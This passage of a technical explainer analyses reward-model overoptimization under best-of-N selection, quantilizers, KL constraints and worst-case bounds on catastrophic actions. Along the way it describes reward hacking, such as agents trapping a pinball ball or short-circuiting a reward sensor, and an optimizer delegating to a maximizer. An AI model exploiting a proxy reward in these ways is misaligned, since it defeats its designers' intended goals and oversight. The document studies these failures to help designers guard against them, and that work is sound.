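The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the effect of a 100th sample depends mostly on whether $g$ rises or falls around the 99th percentile. If $g$ never falls, more samples never lower the true value of best-of-N. If $g$ rises to a single peak and then falls, the true value does the same as $N$ grows, and it is safe to stop at the first sample that brings no improvement. The true value can't have more turning points than $g$.

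### Three outcomes when true value is bounded

Many tasks have a best possible outcome, such as a correct answer. With bounded true value, the result depends on how quickly the error's density $p_X$ falls far out in the tail, measured by

$$\lambda_* = \lim_{x \to \infty} -\frac{d}{dx}\log p_X(x).$$

If error and true value are independent and this limit exists, the true value of best-of-N converges to

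$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda_* V}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda_* V}]},$$

where both averages are over the base distribution. An extra unit of true value saves one unit of error, and $\lambda_*$ is the logarithm of how much more likely that makes the score. The last column of the table applies the formula to a task where half the base model's answers are correct, with $V = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

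| Error distribution | $\lambda_*$ | Limit of true value | Share correct in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | the maximum | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 0.5 | 2 | a plateau | 88% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | a plateau | 73% |
| Student-t, power law, lognormal | 0 | the base average | 50% |

With normal or Laplace (two-sided exponential) errors, true value never falls as $N$ grows, whatever the base distribution of true value. The researchers prove this for every error density whose logarithm is concave. For any other error density within their assumptions, $g$ falls somewhere on at least one task with two possible true values.

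Selection can approach these limits slowly as $N$ grows. With normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ and true value spread evenly up to its maximum, the shortfall from that maximum is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is about $0.28\sigma$ at $N = 512$ and still $0.19\sigma$ at $N = 10^6$. With Student-t errors of $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the remaining gain shrinks like $N^{-1/\nu}$, so it disappears quickly for small $\nu$ and very slowly for large $\nu$. On a task where half the base answers are correct, the best $N$ is 5 for $\nu = 1$, 11 for $\nu = 3$ and between 22 and 24 for $\nu = 5$.

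A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that a larger $N$ is safe. Changing $g$ only in the top millionth of scores alters the true value of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.1% of the range of true values. Yet mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into normal ones changes the large-$N$ limit of the true value from the maximum to the base average. With a smaller share, the decline appears at a larger $N$.

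### Synthetic tests

The researchers tested these predictions on simulated scores with $N$ up to 512. They combined three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six correlations (0.5 to 0.95) between proxy reward and true value, giving 162 cells with 20,000 sets of candidates each. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to $N = 512$ was statistically clear.

The main test used the 54 cells in which true value was uniform, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom produced downturns at all six correlations, or 24 cells in total. Normal errors produced none, and Laplace errors gave plateaus or a maximum at the largest $N$. Student-t errors with $\nu = 30$ degrees of freedom also showed no downturn, although the theory predicts one eventually. At $N = 512$, the factor $N^{-1/\nu}$ is still 0.81 for $\nu = 30$,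 compared with 0.08 for $\nu = 2.5$.

A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from $N = 12$ to $N = 32$ and shrank the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at $N = 128$ and the fall was only 0.018 standard deviations, which is a real decline but would hardly matter in practice at these budgets.

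Of the other distributions of true value, the two-valued one gave 28 downturns and the normal one gave 17. Normally distributed true value has no maximum, so the three-outcome result does not apply to it. Theorem 5 still predicts that the average will eventually return to its base level under Student-t errors, but many of those cells had not turned down by $N = 512$.

### When error depends on true value

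Independence is a strong assumption because a reward model may score good answers consistently but give bad answers scores ranging from very low to very high. Kwa and colleagues note that their favourable results no longer hold when the assumption is weakened in obvious ways.

Some dependence is harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let true value and error be jointly normal with mean zero, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$. If true value has the larger variance, the average true value of outputs scoring above $m$ grows like

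$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the multiplier is 0.8 when error and true value are uncorrelated ($c = 0$), 0.71 when $c = 0.25$, and 1 when $c = -0.25$, so selection raises true value in all three cases. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between proxy reward and true value among the selected outputs still goes to zero, so a correlation near zero there doesn't mean that selection has stopped helping. If the error varies more than true value, $a + c$ can be negative, as in the earlier example with $X = -2V$, and selection then lowers true value without limit.

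Joint normality keeps the spread of the error the same at every true value. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample where the spread varies. The true value is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The conclusion of Theorem 6 fails here, even though the error has a light tail and averages zero at every true value.

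An output can score above 10 by having a true value above 10 and no error, with probability about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, or by having a true value in the noisy band and a large error, with probability about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Almost every output that passes therefore comes from the band. Within the band, outputs near the top edge need slightly smaller errors to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold. The average true value of the selected outputs is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at 100, and it converges to 1. The footnote incorrectly gives the limit as 0, but its conclusion still holds because true value stays bounded instead of going to infinity.

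Selection becomes harmful if we move the noisy band so that only outputs with true values between −3 and −2 have errors. At high thresholds, nearly all the selected outputs come from this band, and their average true value converges to −2 as the threshold rises. The base average is still 0, and every error still has a light tail.

*Whether or Where?* proves a general version for bounded true value. If errors are normal with mean zero and their standard deviation $\sigma(v)$ varies continuously with true value, best-of-N converges to the true value at which $\sigma$ is largest, provided that there is only one such value. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the chance of a score $s$ at true value $v$, which includes the terms

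$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} + \frac{s v}{\sigma(v)^2}.$$

When $\sigma$ is the same for all outputs, the first term is also the same for all of them, and the second term favours outputs with high true value. When $\sigma$ varies, the first term dominates at high scores because it grows with $s^2$, and it favours the outputs with the widest errors. If those outputs have lower true value than average, best-of-N ends up doing worse than random choice.

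The researchers simulated this in 12 more cells, using the uniform distribution of true value. In six of them, the error's spread was about 7.4 times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. Four of these had clear downturns, with peaks at $N = 4$, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The largest fall was 1.94, and since true value could not exceed 1.73, that cell must have ended below the base average of 0. The other two, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, had no downturn by $N = 512$. In the remaining six cells, the best outputs had the widest errors, and all six did best at the largest $N$.

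For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline begins. They assume that right answers have normal scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers normal scores with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N first improves and then fails, with accuracy going to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

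$$N^* = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}.$$

This is only a leading-order estimate, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the difference in spread. In the table, right answers score 1 point higher on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | $N^*$ |
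|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |
| 1.25 | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 75% | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

The three reward models would score almost equally well on a test that compares pairs of answers. The first would become harmful after a few samples, while the third would stay harmless for any number of samples a developer could feasibly draw.

These results may explain overoptimization, in which true value falls as optimization of a reward model continues. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated it with small reward models in 2023. Kwa and colleagues found this puzzling, because the rewards they measured appeared light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors should not cause a decline. They suspect that error and true value are dependent, perhaps because optimizing for high error brings out features that people dislike. Errors that vary more widely on bad outputs would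 be enough to cause the decline, and they are plausible because an answer can be bad in many ways, some of which a reward model may score too highly. Kwa and colleagues also allow for a simpler explanation, that the models in the 2023 experiments had heavy-tailed errors or that a better search would find such errors in open models too.

Dependence can also make heavy tails worse. Theorem 5 guarantees a return to the base average only for independent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where true value is exponential with mean 1, worse outputs have larger errors, and the errors overall follow a power law. With a tail of $x^{-3}$, outputs scoring above 100 have an average true value of about one millionth, close to the minimum of 0. In this construction, the average falls faster as the score threshold rises if the power law is lighter, because a large error is then even stronger evidence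 of a bad output.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6, average true value has no such floor and goes to minus infinity as selection tightens. In their setup, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, but its power-law tail is slightly heavier for worse outputs. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad outputs would therefore not detect the problem.

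### What a cap on the probability ratio secures

Average true value falls to minus infinity here only as selection becomes stricter without limit. At any fixed $N$, the probability ratio is capped, so average true value stays finite if the average absolute true value under the base distribution is finite. The same cap bounds the expected hidden cost, and the quantilizer theorem gives the precise statement.

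The cap also limits the proxy reward. If scores are never negative, their average under best-of-N is at most $N$ times the base average, however heavy the tail. For tails that shrink like $e^{-x^\theta}$, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* gives a much tighter limit, proportional to $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$ for large $N$. With the tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the base average is 2, and the best-of-N average is about 58 for $N = 1{,}000$ and 209 for $N = 1{,}000{,}000$. With the same tail, a KL limit of even 0.01 nats would allow an arbitrarily high average score.

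Neither limit guarantees that true value rises. With the same cap of $N$, the average true value of best-of-N outputs can approach the best possible value, plateau, return to the base average or fall below it, depending on the true value of the highest-scoring base outputs. A developer can enforce the cap without knowing anything about those outputs, but needs evidence that they are better than average to count on a gain.

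## The quantilizer guarantee and what it assumes about hidden cost

A cap on the probability ratio limits expected harm even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor proved this for quantilizers. Let $D$ be the base distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer that samples from its top fraction $q$. If the proxy error $X = U - V$ is a hidden cost, so that no action has a negative error, then

$$\begin{aligned}
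\mathbb{E}_Q[X] &= \sum_a Q(a)\,X(a) \\
&\le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,X(a) \\
&= \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[X].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$ for every action and $X(a)$ is never negative, so replacing $Q(a)$ with $D(a)/q$ can only raise the sum. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. MIRI gave these two figures when it announced Taylor's paper. The same derivation works for best-of-N, with $N$ in place of $1/q$.

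The proof makes no assumption about how cost relates to proxy reward, so the guarantee holds even if the costliest actions are the ones with the highest proxy reward. Costs can also be heavy-tailed, as long as their average under the base distribution is finite.

If that average is at most $k$, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - k/q$. The table shows this bound for $k = 0.01$ and proxy rewards that are exponentially distributed with mean 1 under the base distribution.

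| $q$ | Average proxy reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 0.1 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 1 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 7.91 | 10 | −2.09 |

Each tenfold cut in $q$ adds 2.3 to the average proxy reward and multiplies the possible cost by ten. A heavier-tailed proxy reward changes the best $q$, but stricter selection still weakens the guarantee beyond some point. If the proxy reward has a finite mean under the base distribution, its average over the top fraction $q$ grows more slowly than $1/q$ as $q$ shrinks, so for any $k$ above zero the guarantee eventually falls without limit.

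### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then assigns the hidden costs, subject only to the rule that the base distribution's expected cost may not exceed $k$. Suppose the policy $P$ has its highest probability ratio, $t$, at the action $a^*$. The adversary gives $a^*$ a cost of $k/D(a^*)$ and every other action a cost of zero. The base distribution's expected cost is then exactly $k$, and the policy's is

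$$P(a^*)\,\frac{k}{D(a^*)} = tk.$$

Moving any of the cost to an action with a lower probability ratio would use the same share of the budget but add less to the policy's expected cost. The worst-case expected cost is therefore $k$ times the highest ratio, whatever the policy's other features. A small KL divergence does not guarantee that this ratio is low, since the policies in Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues have tiny divergences but ratios in the billions.

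To maximize expected proxy reward while keeping every ratio at or below $t$, a policy gives the highest-scoring action $t$ times its base probability, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. This policy is the quantilizer with $q = 1/t$.

There is also a simple description of the best $q$. When scores are continuous and $k$ is small enough, there is a cutoff score $M$ that base scores exceed by exactly $k$ on average, counting scores below $M$ as an excess of zero:

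$$\mathbb{E}_D[\max(U - M,\, 0)] = k.$$

An adversary can use the whole budget to lower the true value of every action that scores above $M$ to $M$, so no policy can guarantee an average true value above $M$. The quantilizer with cutoff $M$ guarantees an average true value of at least $M$, because its average score is $M + k/q$ and its expected hidden cost is at most $k/q$. In the table's example, the best $q$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 4.61. If doing nothing is worth more than $M$ to the designers, the cautious choice is not to run the system.

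A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, considers this optimality result a more important part of Taylor's work than the idea of staying near a safe policy. As the commenter paraphrases it, designers can't do better than a quantilizer if they know only that costs are never negative and that the base policy's expected cost has a limit. The commenter adds that best-of-N and KL-constrained training are optimal by other criteria. A comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post that rederives Taylor's bound, makes the broader claim that almost every reasonable way of restraining a policy is optimal against some adversary. If so, optimality alone is little reason to prefer quantilizers, and the case for them depends on whether real hidden costs satisfy the constraints placed on the adversary.

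### A costly action inside the base distribution

Suppose the base distribution contains an action with probability $10^{-6}$ and a hidden cost of $10^9$. The action adds 1,000 to the base's expected cost. If it ranks in the top 1% by proxy reward, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it one time in 10,000, which adds 100,000 to the quantilizer's expected cost. If it ranks below the cutoff, the quantilizer never takes it, so it adds nothing.

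The factor of 100 holds in both cases, but designers are likely to get $k$ wrong. Someone who estimates it from 100,000 recorded actions has about a 90% chance of never seeing the costly action, in which case the estimate omits the entire 1,000. Ruling out a disaster rate above one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million records without a disaster, and those records still can't be used to estimate how much a disaster costs. If the probability that the hidden cost exceeds $x$ falls as $1/x$, the base's expected cost is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound, even though every finite set of records has a finite average.

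The quantilizer guarantee needs only the average hidden cost to be finite, so a single action's cost can be arbitrarily large if such actions are rare enough. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* said that the guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action, and the post's author agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. That doubt also applies to the average, because nobody can measure the costs of actions that nobody has observed. A limit on their contribution to the average has to come from an argument about how bad and how likely they could be.

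The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution, which can be worse than it looks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a base distribution made by prompting a language model to describe how a good person would carry out a task. The model might instead describe the plan of someone who merely believes they are good. With stronger selection for capability, it might write as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. One commenter expected this kind of problem to matter more in practice than the factor of $1/q$, which seems right for any base distribution learned from internet text. A hundredfold increase in a negligible risk is tolerable, but the risk under the base distribution first has to be shown to be negligible.

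### Actions outside the base distribution

If a policy sometimes takes an action that the base distribution never takes, the adversary can give that action any cost without using any of the budget, so the policy has no guarantee. Carey points out that this affects every rule that picks a single action from a continuous range, because each individual action there has a base probability of zero. These rules include algorithms that choose the action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human demonstrations, even though they look like a compromise between optimizing and imitating.

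This also explains why a quantilizer randomizes. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked why the agent should not take the 95th-percentile action every time. If that action has a base probability of one in a million, always taking it gives a probability ratio of a million, so its worst-case cost is a million times $k$. Choosing randomly from the top 10% gives a ratio of 10.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-N can't leave the base distribution's support, since it only returns outputs that the base model produced. But a neural network trained to imitate the best demonstrations can generalize to actions that no demonstrator took. Taylor's bound then applies to the distribution the network was supposed to learn, not the one it learned.

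### When the proxy can also underrate actions

The remaining assumption is that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey examined what happens without it. The hidden reward, $V - U$, is the proxy error with its sign reversed. If the designers know only that the average proxy error under the base distribution is at most $k$, the best policy depends on how large or small the hidden reward of a single action can be.

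| Limit on each action's hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most $b$ | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - k/q - (1/q - 1)\,b$ |
| At least $-b$ | Maximizer or exact imitator, whichever has the higher guarantee | $\max U - b$ or $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |
| None | Exact imitator | $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |

With $b = 0$, the top row is Taylor's theorem. For larger $b$, adding $b$ to every proxy error makes them all nonnegative, so Taylor's argument applies to the shifted errors. Subtracting $b$ again gives the formula. The extra term can be large. Suppose a proxy underrates 99% of the base's actions by 10 points and overrates the other 1% by 990, so that its average error is zero. If the overrated actions have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer takes only those, and its true value falls 990 short of its proxy reward. The formula also gives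 990 for $k = 0$ and $b = 10$.

In the middle row, no action can be worse than its score by more than $b$, so a maximizer loses at most $b$. A quantilizer with $q$ below 1 can lose just as much. An adversary can make every action the quantilizer takes worse than its score by $b$, and keep the base distribution's average error low by putting large hidden rewards on the actions below the quantilizer's cutoff, which it never takes. For example, let scores be uniform from 0 to 10, with $b = 3$ and $k = 1$. The maximizer is guaranteed 7 and the imitator 4. The 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed only 6.5, because it can lose as much as the maximizer but its average score is 9.5 instead of 10.

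Carey's Theorem 8, as printed, is slightly too strong. It states that an adversary can hold any policy to at most the smaller of the two guarantees, which would put the maximizer below its own guarantee whenever the imitator's is lower. The proof shows that the adversary can hold any policy to a weighted average of the two, so the correct upper bound is the larger guarantee, and the advice to maximize or imitate still holds.

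If hidden costs and hidden rewards can both be arbitrarily large, even a slight departure from the base distribution loses the guarantee. Any different policy takes some action more often than the base does and some other action less often. Suppose the base chooses equally between A and B, and a policy chooses A 51% of the time. An adversary gives A a hidden cost of 1 million and B a hidden reward of 1 million. The base's average error is zero, but the policy loses 20,000 on average. Multiplying both numbers by any factor multiplies the policy's loss by the same factor and leaves the base's average at zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

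This result depends on letting hidden rewards offset hidden costs in the base's average. If the designers have a limit $k$ on the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, an adversary gains nothing by adding hidden rewards, because they count toward the limit too. Taylor's guarantee of $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - k/q$ then holds again without any limit on single errors, and *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* notes that the best policy under such a limit is always a quantilizer. In the example with A and B, the average error is zero but its average size is 1 million. The choice between quantilizing and imitating therefore depends on which of these averages the designers can justify limiting. A good track record among human demonstrators shows that gains and losses roughly balanced, which is weaker than knowing a limit on the average size of the error.

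MIRI's notice mentions Taylor's related result that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The base distribution may then have huge hidden costs and equally huge hidden benefits, and a quantilizer may keep the costs while losing the benefits.

Carey thought the case with no limits fit fully general autonomous tasks. Ordinary human actions can have complicated effects far into the future, some extremely good and others extremely bad, and a score covers only the near-term ones. Exact imitation stays safe in theory, which Carey took as a reason to work on systems that imitate human reasoning, though such systems could think faster than people but not better. Carey left the matter open for narrower tasks. A quantilizer would suit a task where a modest improvement on the demonstrators is enough, the score and the demonstrations together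 cover everything important, and the system would not make rare, unseen benefits rarer.

### Carey's experiments

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games, each modified so that the proxy reward differed from the true value. For each game, a neural network learned to imitate all the recorded human play, and quantilizers learned from only the recordings in the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% by proxy reward. A reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy directly.

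| Game | Recordings | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q = 0.01$, little different at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

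The quantilizers had higher true value than the maximizer in all three games, although the theory didn't guarantee it. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong.

The results do not follow the theory, since quantilizers did best in Hopper although only Video Pinball had one-sided errors. Video Pinball's true value was the game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball. Hopper's proxy was more informative, because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, and Hopper had far more data. The top 1% of recordings comes to about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and four recordings are too few for a network to learn much. Training on higher-scoring pinball games didn't reliably raise the proxy reward. These experiments illustrate how a maximizer exploits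 a bad score, but they hardly test Taylor's bound, which concerns the worst case over possible hidden costs.

### Cutting off the very top

If the highest scores are the most suspicious, a quantilizer could discard them too. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* proposed sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%.

Under Taylor's assumptions, the band is worse than the top 10%. Both policies have a probability ratio of 10 and therefore the same worst-case cost, but the band has lower scores. With the exponential scores used earlier and $k = 0.01$, the top 10% guarantees 3.20 and the band only 2.25. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles gives lower scores than the top 10% and also a higher worst-case cost, because concentrating all the probability on 9% of the base raises the ratio to 11.1.

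The argument for cutting assumes that designers know something about where the errors are. Consider a task where half of the base model's answers are right. Right answers have a true value of 1, wrong answers have a true value of 0, and errors are independent of true value. The table compares two policies for this task, each with a probability ratio of 10.

| Error distribution | Right answers, top 10% | Right answers, 70th to 80th percentile |
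|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87% | 68% |
| Student-t, one degree of freedom | 57% | 72% |

With the heavy-tailed Student-t errors, an answer is most likely to be right if it scores about 1.6 (the 75th percentile). An answer that scores 100 is right only 50.5% of the time. Answers in the middle band are then right more often than those at the top, by 15 percentage points. If the errors were actually normal, a designer who chose the middle band would lose 19 percentage points.

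*AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, a 2023 report from the research programme AI Safety Camp, studies this kind of problem under several known error distributions. In one example, each action's error is normal but the size of the error varies from action to action. Expected true value is highest at modest proxy rewards and falls back to its average at extreme ones. In another, the errors cluster around several values, and expected true value rises and falls repeatedly as the proxy reward increases, so no single cutoff for high proxy rewards would be right. An agent with correct beliefs about the errors does best by taking the action with the highest expected true value, and it does not need to randomize. The team doubts that anyone will have correct beliefs, because optimization leads towards actions on which designers have little data. An agent that maximizes expected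 true value under mistaken beliefs is again optimizing a flawed proxy.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* derives a cutoff for the top actions by changing the adversary's rules. Its agent has a probability distribution over each action's true value, and the designers know how well these distributions fit on average under the base distribution. The adversary must use much of its budget to move the true value far from a precise estimate, but very little to make the true value low when the estimate is vague. A high but vague estimate is therefore worth little in the worst case, and the best policy in the post's toy example drops the top actions when their estimates are too noisy. This cutoff is more principled than a fixed percentile, but it assumes that the agent can recognize which of its estimates are unreliable.

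The reader who proposed sampling from the 85th to 95th percentiles was told that it wouldn't help much, because that range most likely contains bad actions too. Whether this is right depends on the kind of error. If bad actions have enormous scores, as when an agent hacks its own bank balance, excluding the top 5% removes them. But actions with ordinary scores and hidden damage, such as a profitable trade that causes a market crash, can be at any percentile. Suppose the action with probability $10^{-6}$ and cost $10^9$ is between the 85th and 95th percentiles. It then adds as much to the expected cost of sampling from that range as it would add to the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer if it were in the top 10%.

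Soft best-of-N keeps the top outputs but relies on them less, drawing $N$ candidates and choosing among them at random, with higher scores favoured. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. As $N$ grew, ordinary best-of-N increasingly chose candidates whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers compared ordinary best-of-N with four softer settings on 60 cases, using $N = 75$. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the benefit modest.

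Designers can also keep the same ranking but stop selecting sooner. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a "hacking threshold" beyond which more selection pressure stops helping. Yano and colleagues estimate the risk of drawing too many samples from the reward scores alone. Their method is designed for cases where right and wrong answers form separate clusters of scores, and they leave open what to do when wrong answers score higher on average.

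## How much optimization can raise the probability of a rare costly action

Suppose the base distribution takes one catastrophic action with probability $p = 10^{-6}$, and nobody knows which action it is. The action's maximum probability after optimization depends on the method used to keep the policy close to the base.

For a KL limit, the calculation needs only two outcomes, the catastrophe and everything else. A policy that causes the catastrophe with probability $r$ has a KL divergence of at least

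$$r\log\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-p},$$

and of exactly this much if it leaves the proportions among all other actions unchanged. The worst case is the largest $r$ that fits the budget. A quantilizer multiplies $p$ by at most $1/q$, and best-of-N by at most $N$.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Largest probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| KL limit | 1 | 9.5% |
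| KL limit | 4.6 | 38% |
| KL limit | 10 | 76% |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 4.6 | 0.01% |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 0.01% |

The quantilizer's KL divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, because every action above its cutoff has a probability ratio of 100. That is 46 times the divergence of a policy held to 0.1 nats, yet the quantilizer's worst case is about 120 times lower than that policy's. So when two policies come from different methods, the one with the smaller KL divergence isn't necessarily safer.

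A developer using only a KL limit would have to set it at about 0.00036 nats to guarantee the quantilizer's 0.01% bound. If scores are normally distributed, that limit allows an average gain of 0.027 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for the quantilizer.

All these figures depend on $p$, and a learned base model can have a larger $p$ than the people it imitates. Suppose those people would never take the catastrophic action, but their recorded behaviour doesn't rule it out, so a model trained on that behaviour assigns it a probability of one in a million. Any policy that sometimes takes the action has infinite divergence from the people, but a policy within 10 nats of the model can take it 76% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns of this weakness and proposes a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible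 models of the person gives it. The remaining probability goes to requesting human help. If the imitator is pessimistic enough, a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the person. However, there may be no policy close to such an imitator, and the need for human help may never end.

### Whether the costly action scores well

The worst cases in the table occur only if the catastrophic action also has a high proxy reward. Suppose the KL penalty has fixed strength $\beta$ and all other actions have the same proxy reward. If the catastrophic action's reward is $5\beta$ higher, the optimal policy takes it 0.015% of the time. This rises to 2.2% if the difference is $10\beta$, and to 99.8% if it is $20\beta$. If the catastrophic action's reward is $5\beta$ lower, its probability falls to about 7 in a billion.

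The effect of best-of-n selection similarly depends on how the action's score ranks. Best-of-100 makes an action at the 99th percentile of scores 37 times as likely as it would be without selection, but almost never returns an action at the median.

If cost were independent of score, these increases and decreases would cancel on average. The catastrophic action would have a 1% chance of being in the quantilizer's top 1%, where it becomes 100 times as likely, and a 99% chance of being excluded, so its average probability would stay at $10^{-6}$. The same would be true of a plain maximizer. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) likewise say in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that quantilization would achieve nothing if reward errors fell at random. They recommend it because real errors often occur in the states that optimization leads to. In one of their examples,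 a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

There is also reason to expect catastrophic actions in particular to score well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. Its example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Random actions would hardly endanger the grid, because the agent needs considerable skill even to write a change that the operators would accept. If a proxy rewards competence and catastrophe requires it, catastrophic plans will probably rank above most ordinary ones, so the cutoff may not remove them.

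*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates quantilization with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any of them, but someone who searches as hard as possible for the best apple may end up picking the rotten one. In a heap of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 best-looking apples, so even if the rotten apple looks best, the chance of picking it is 1 in 10,000.

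The illustration assumes a heap known to be nearly all good. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such trusted distributions would come from, and how anyone would estimate the average error under them or settle on an acceptable risk. They also worry that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Suppose the catastrophic action has the highest score, and a developer tries the system 100 times at each setting. The chance of a catastrophe during those trials is 1% at $q = 0.01$, 10% at $q = 0.001$ and 63% at $q = 0.0001$. Proxy reward improves each time $q$ is lowered, and the trials at the first two settings will most likely have looked fine.

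Their remaining objection is that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers, so when it modifies itself or designs a new agent, the result could be a maximizer. MIRI's notice partly answers this by pointing out that delegating to a maximizer is itself an action. If the base distribution does this one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most one time in 10,000. This answer works for a base distribution of, say, office workers, but less well for one made from recordings of programmers, who routinely write and run optimizers.

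### Many decisions

A chance of one in 10,000 is small for one decision but not for a system that makes many. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Over the same period, the base distribution has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, since the expected number of catastrophes is 1 for the quantilizer and 0.01 for the base. But to keep the total risk at 1%, a developer can accept a risk of only about $10^{-6}$ per decision. The base already carries that much risk, so in the worst case there is no room for optimization. After a million decisions, the base itself has a 63% chance of having caused a catastrophe, so a base that is safe enough for one use may not be safe enough for deployment.

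KL limits do much worse here. With a budget of 0.1 nats per decision, the worst-case chance of a catastrophe passes 50% after 58 decisions.

### Harm from a combination of steps

If harm can come from several steps together rather than a single decision, the relevant probability ratio is that of the whole sequence, which is the product of the ratios at each step. Applying $q = 0.1$ at each of ten steps allows a ratio of up to $10^{10}$. Each step is then in the top tenth of ordinary steps, but sampling from the base distribution would produce ten such steps in a row only about once in ten billion attempts.

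A developer can avoid this by treating the whole policy as one action, as Carey did for the three games. The quantilizer then ranks policies by their total proxy reward over an episode and samples from the top tenth, so no sequence becomes more than ten times as likely as before.

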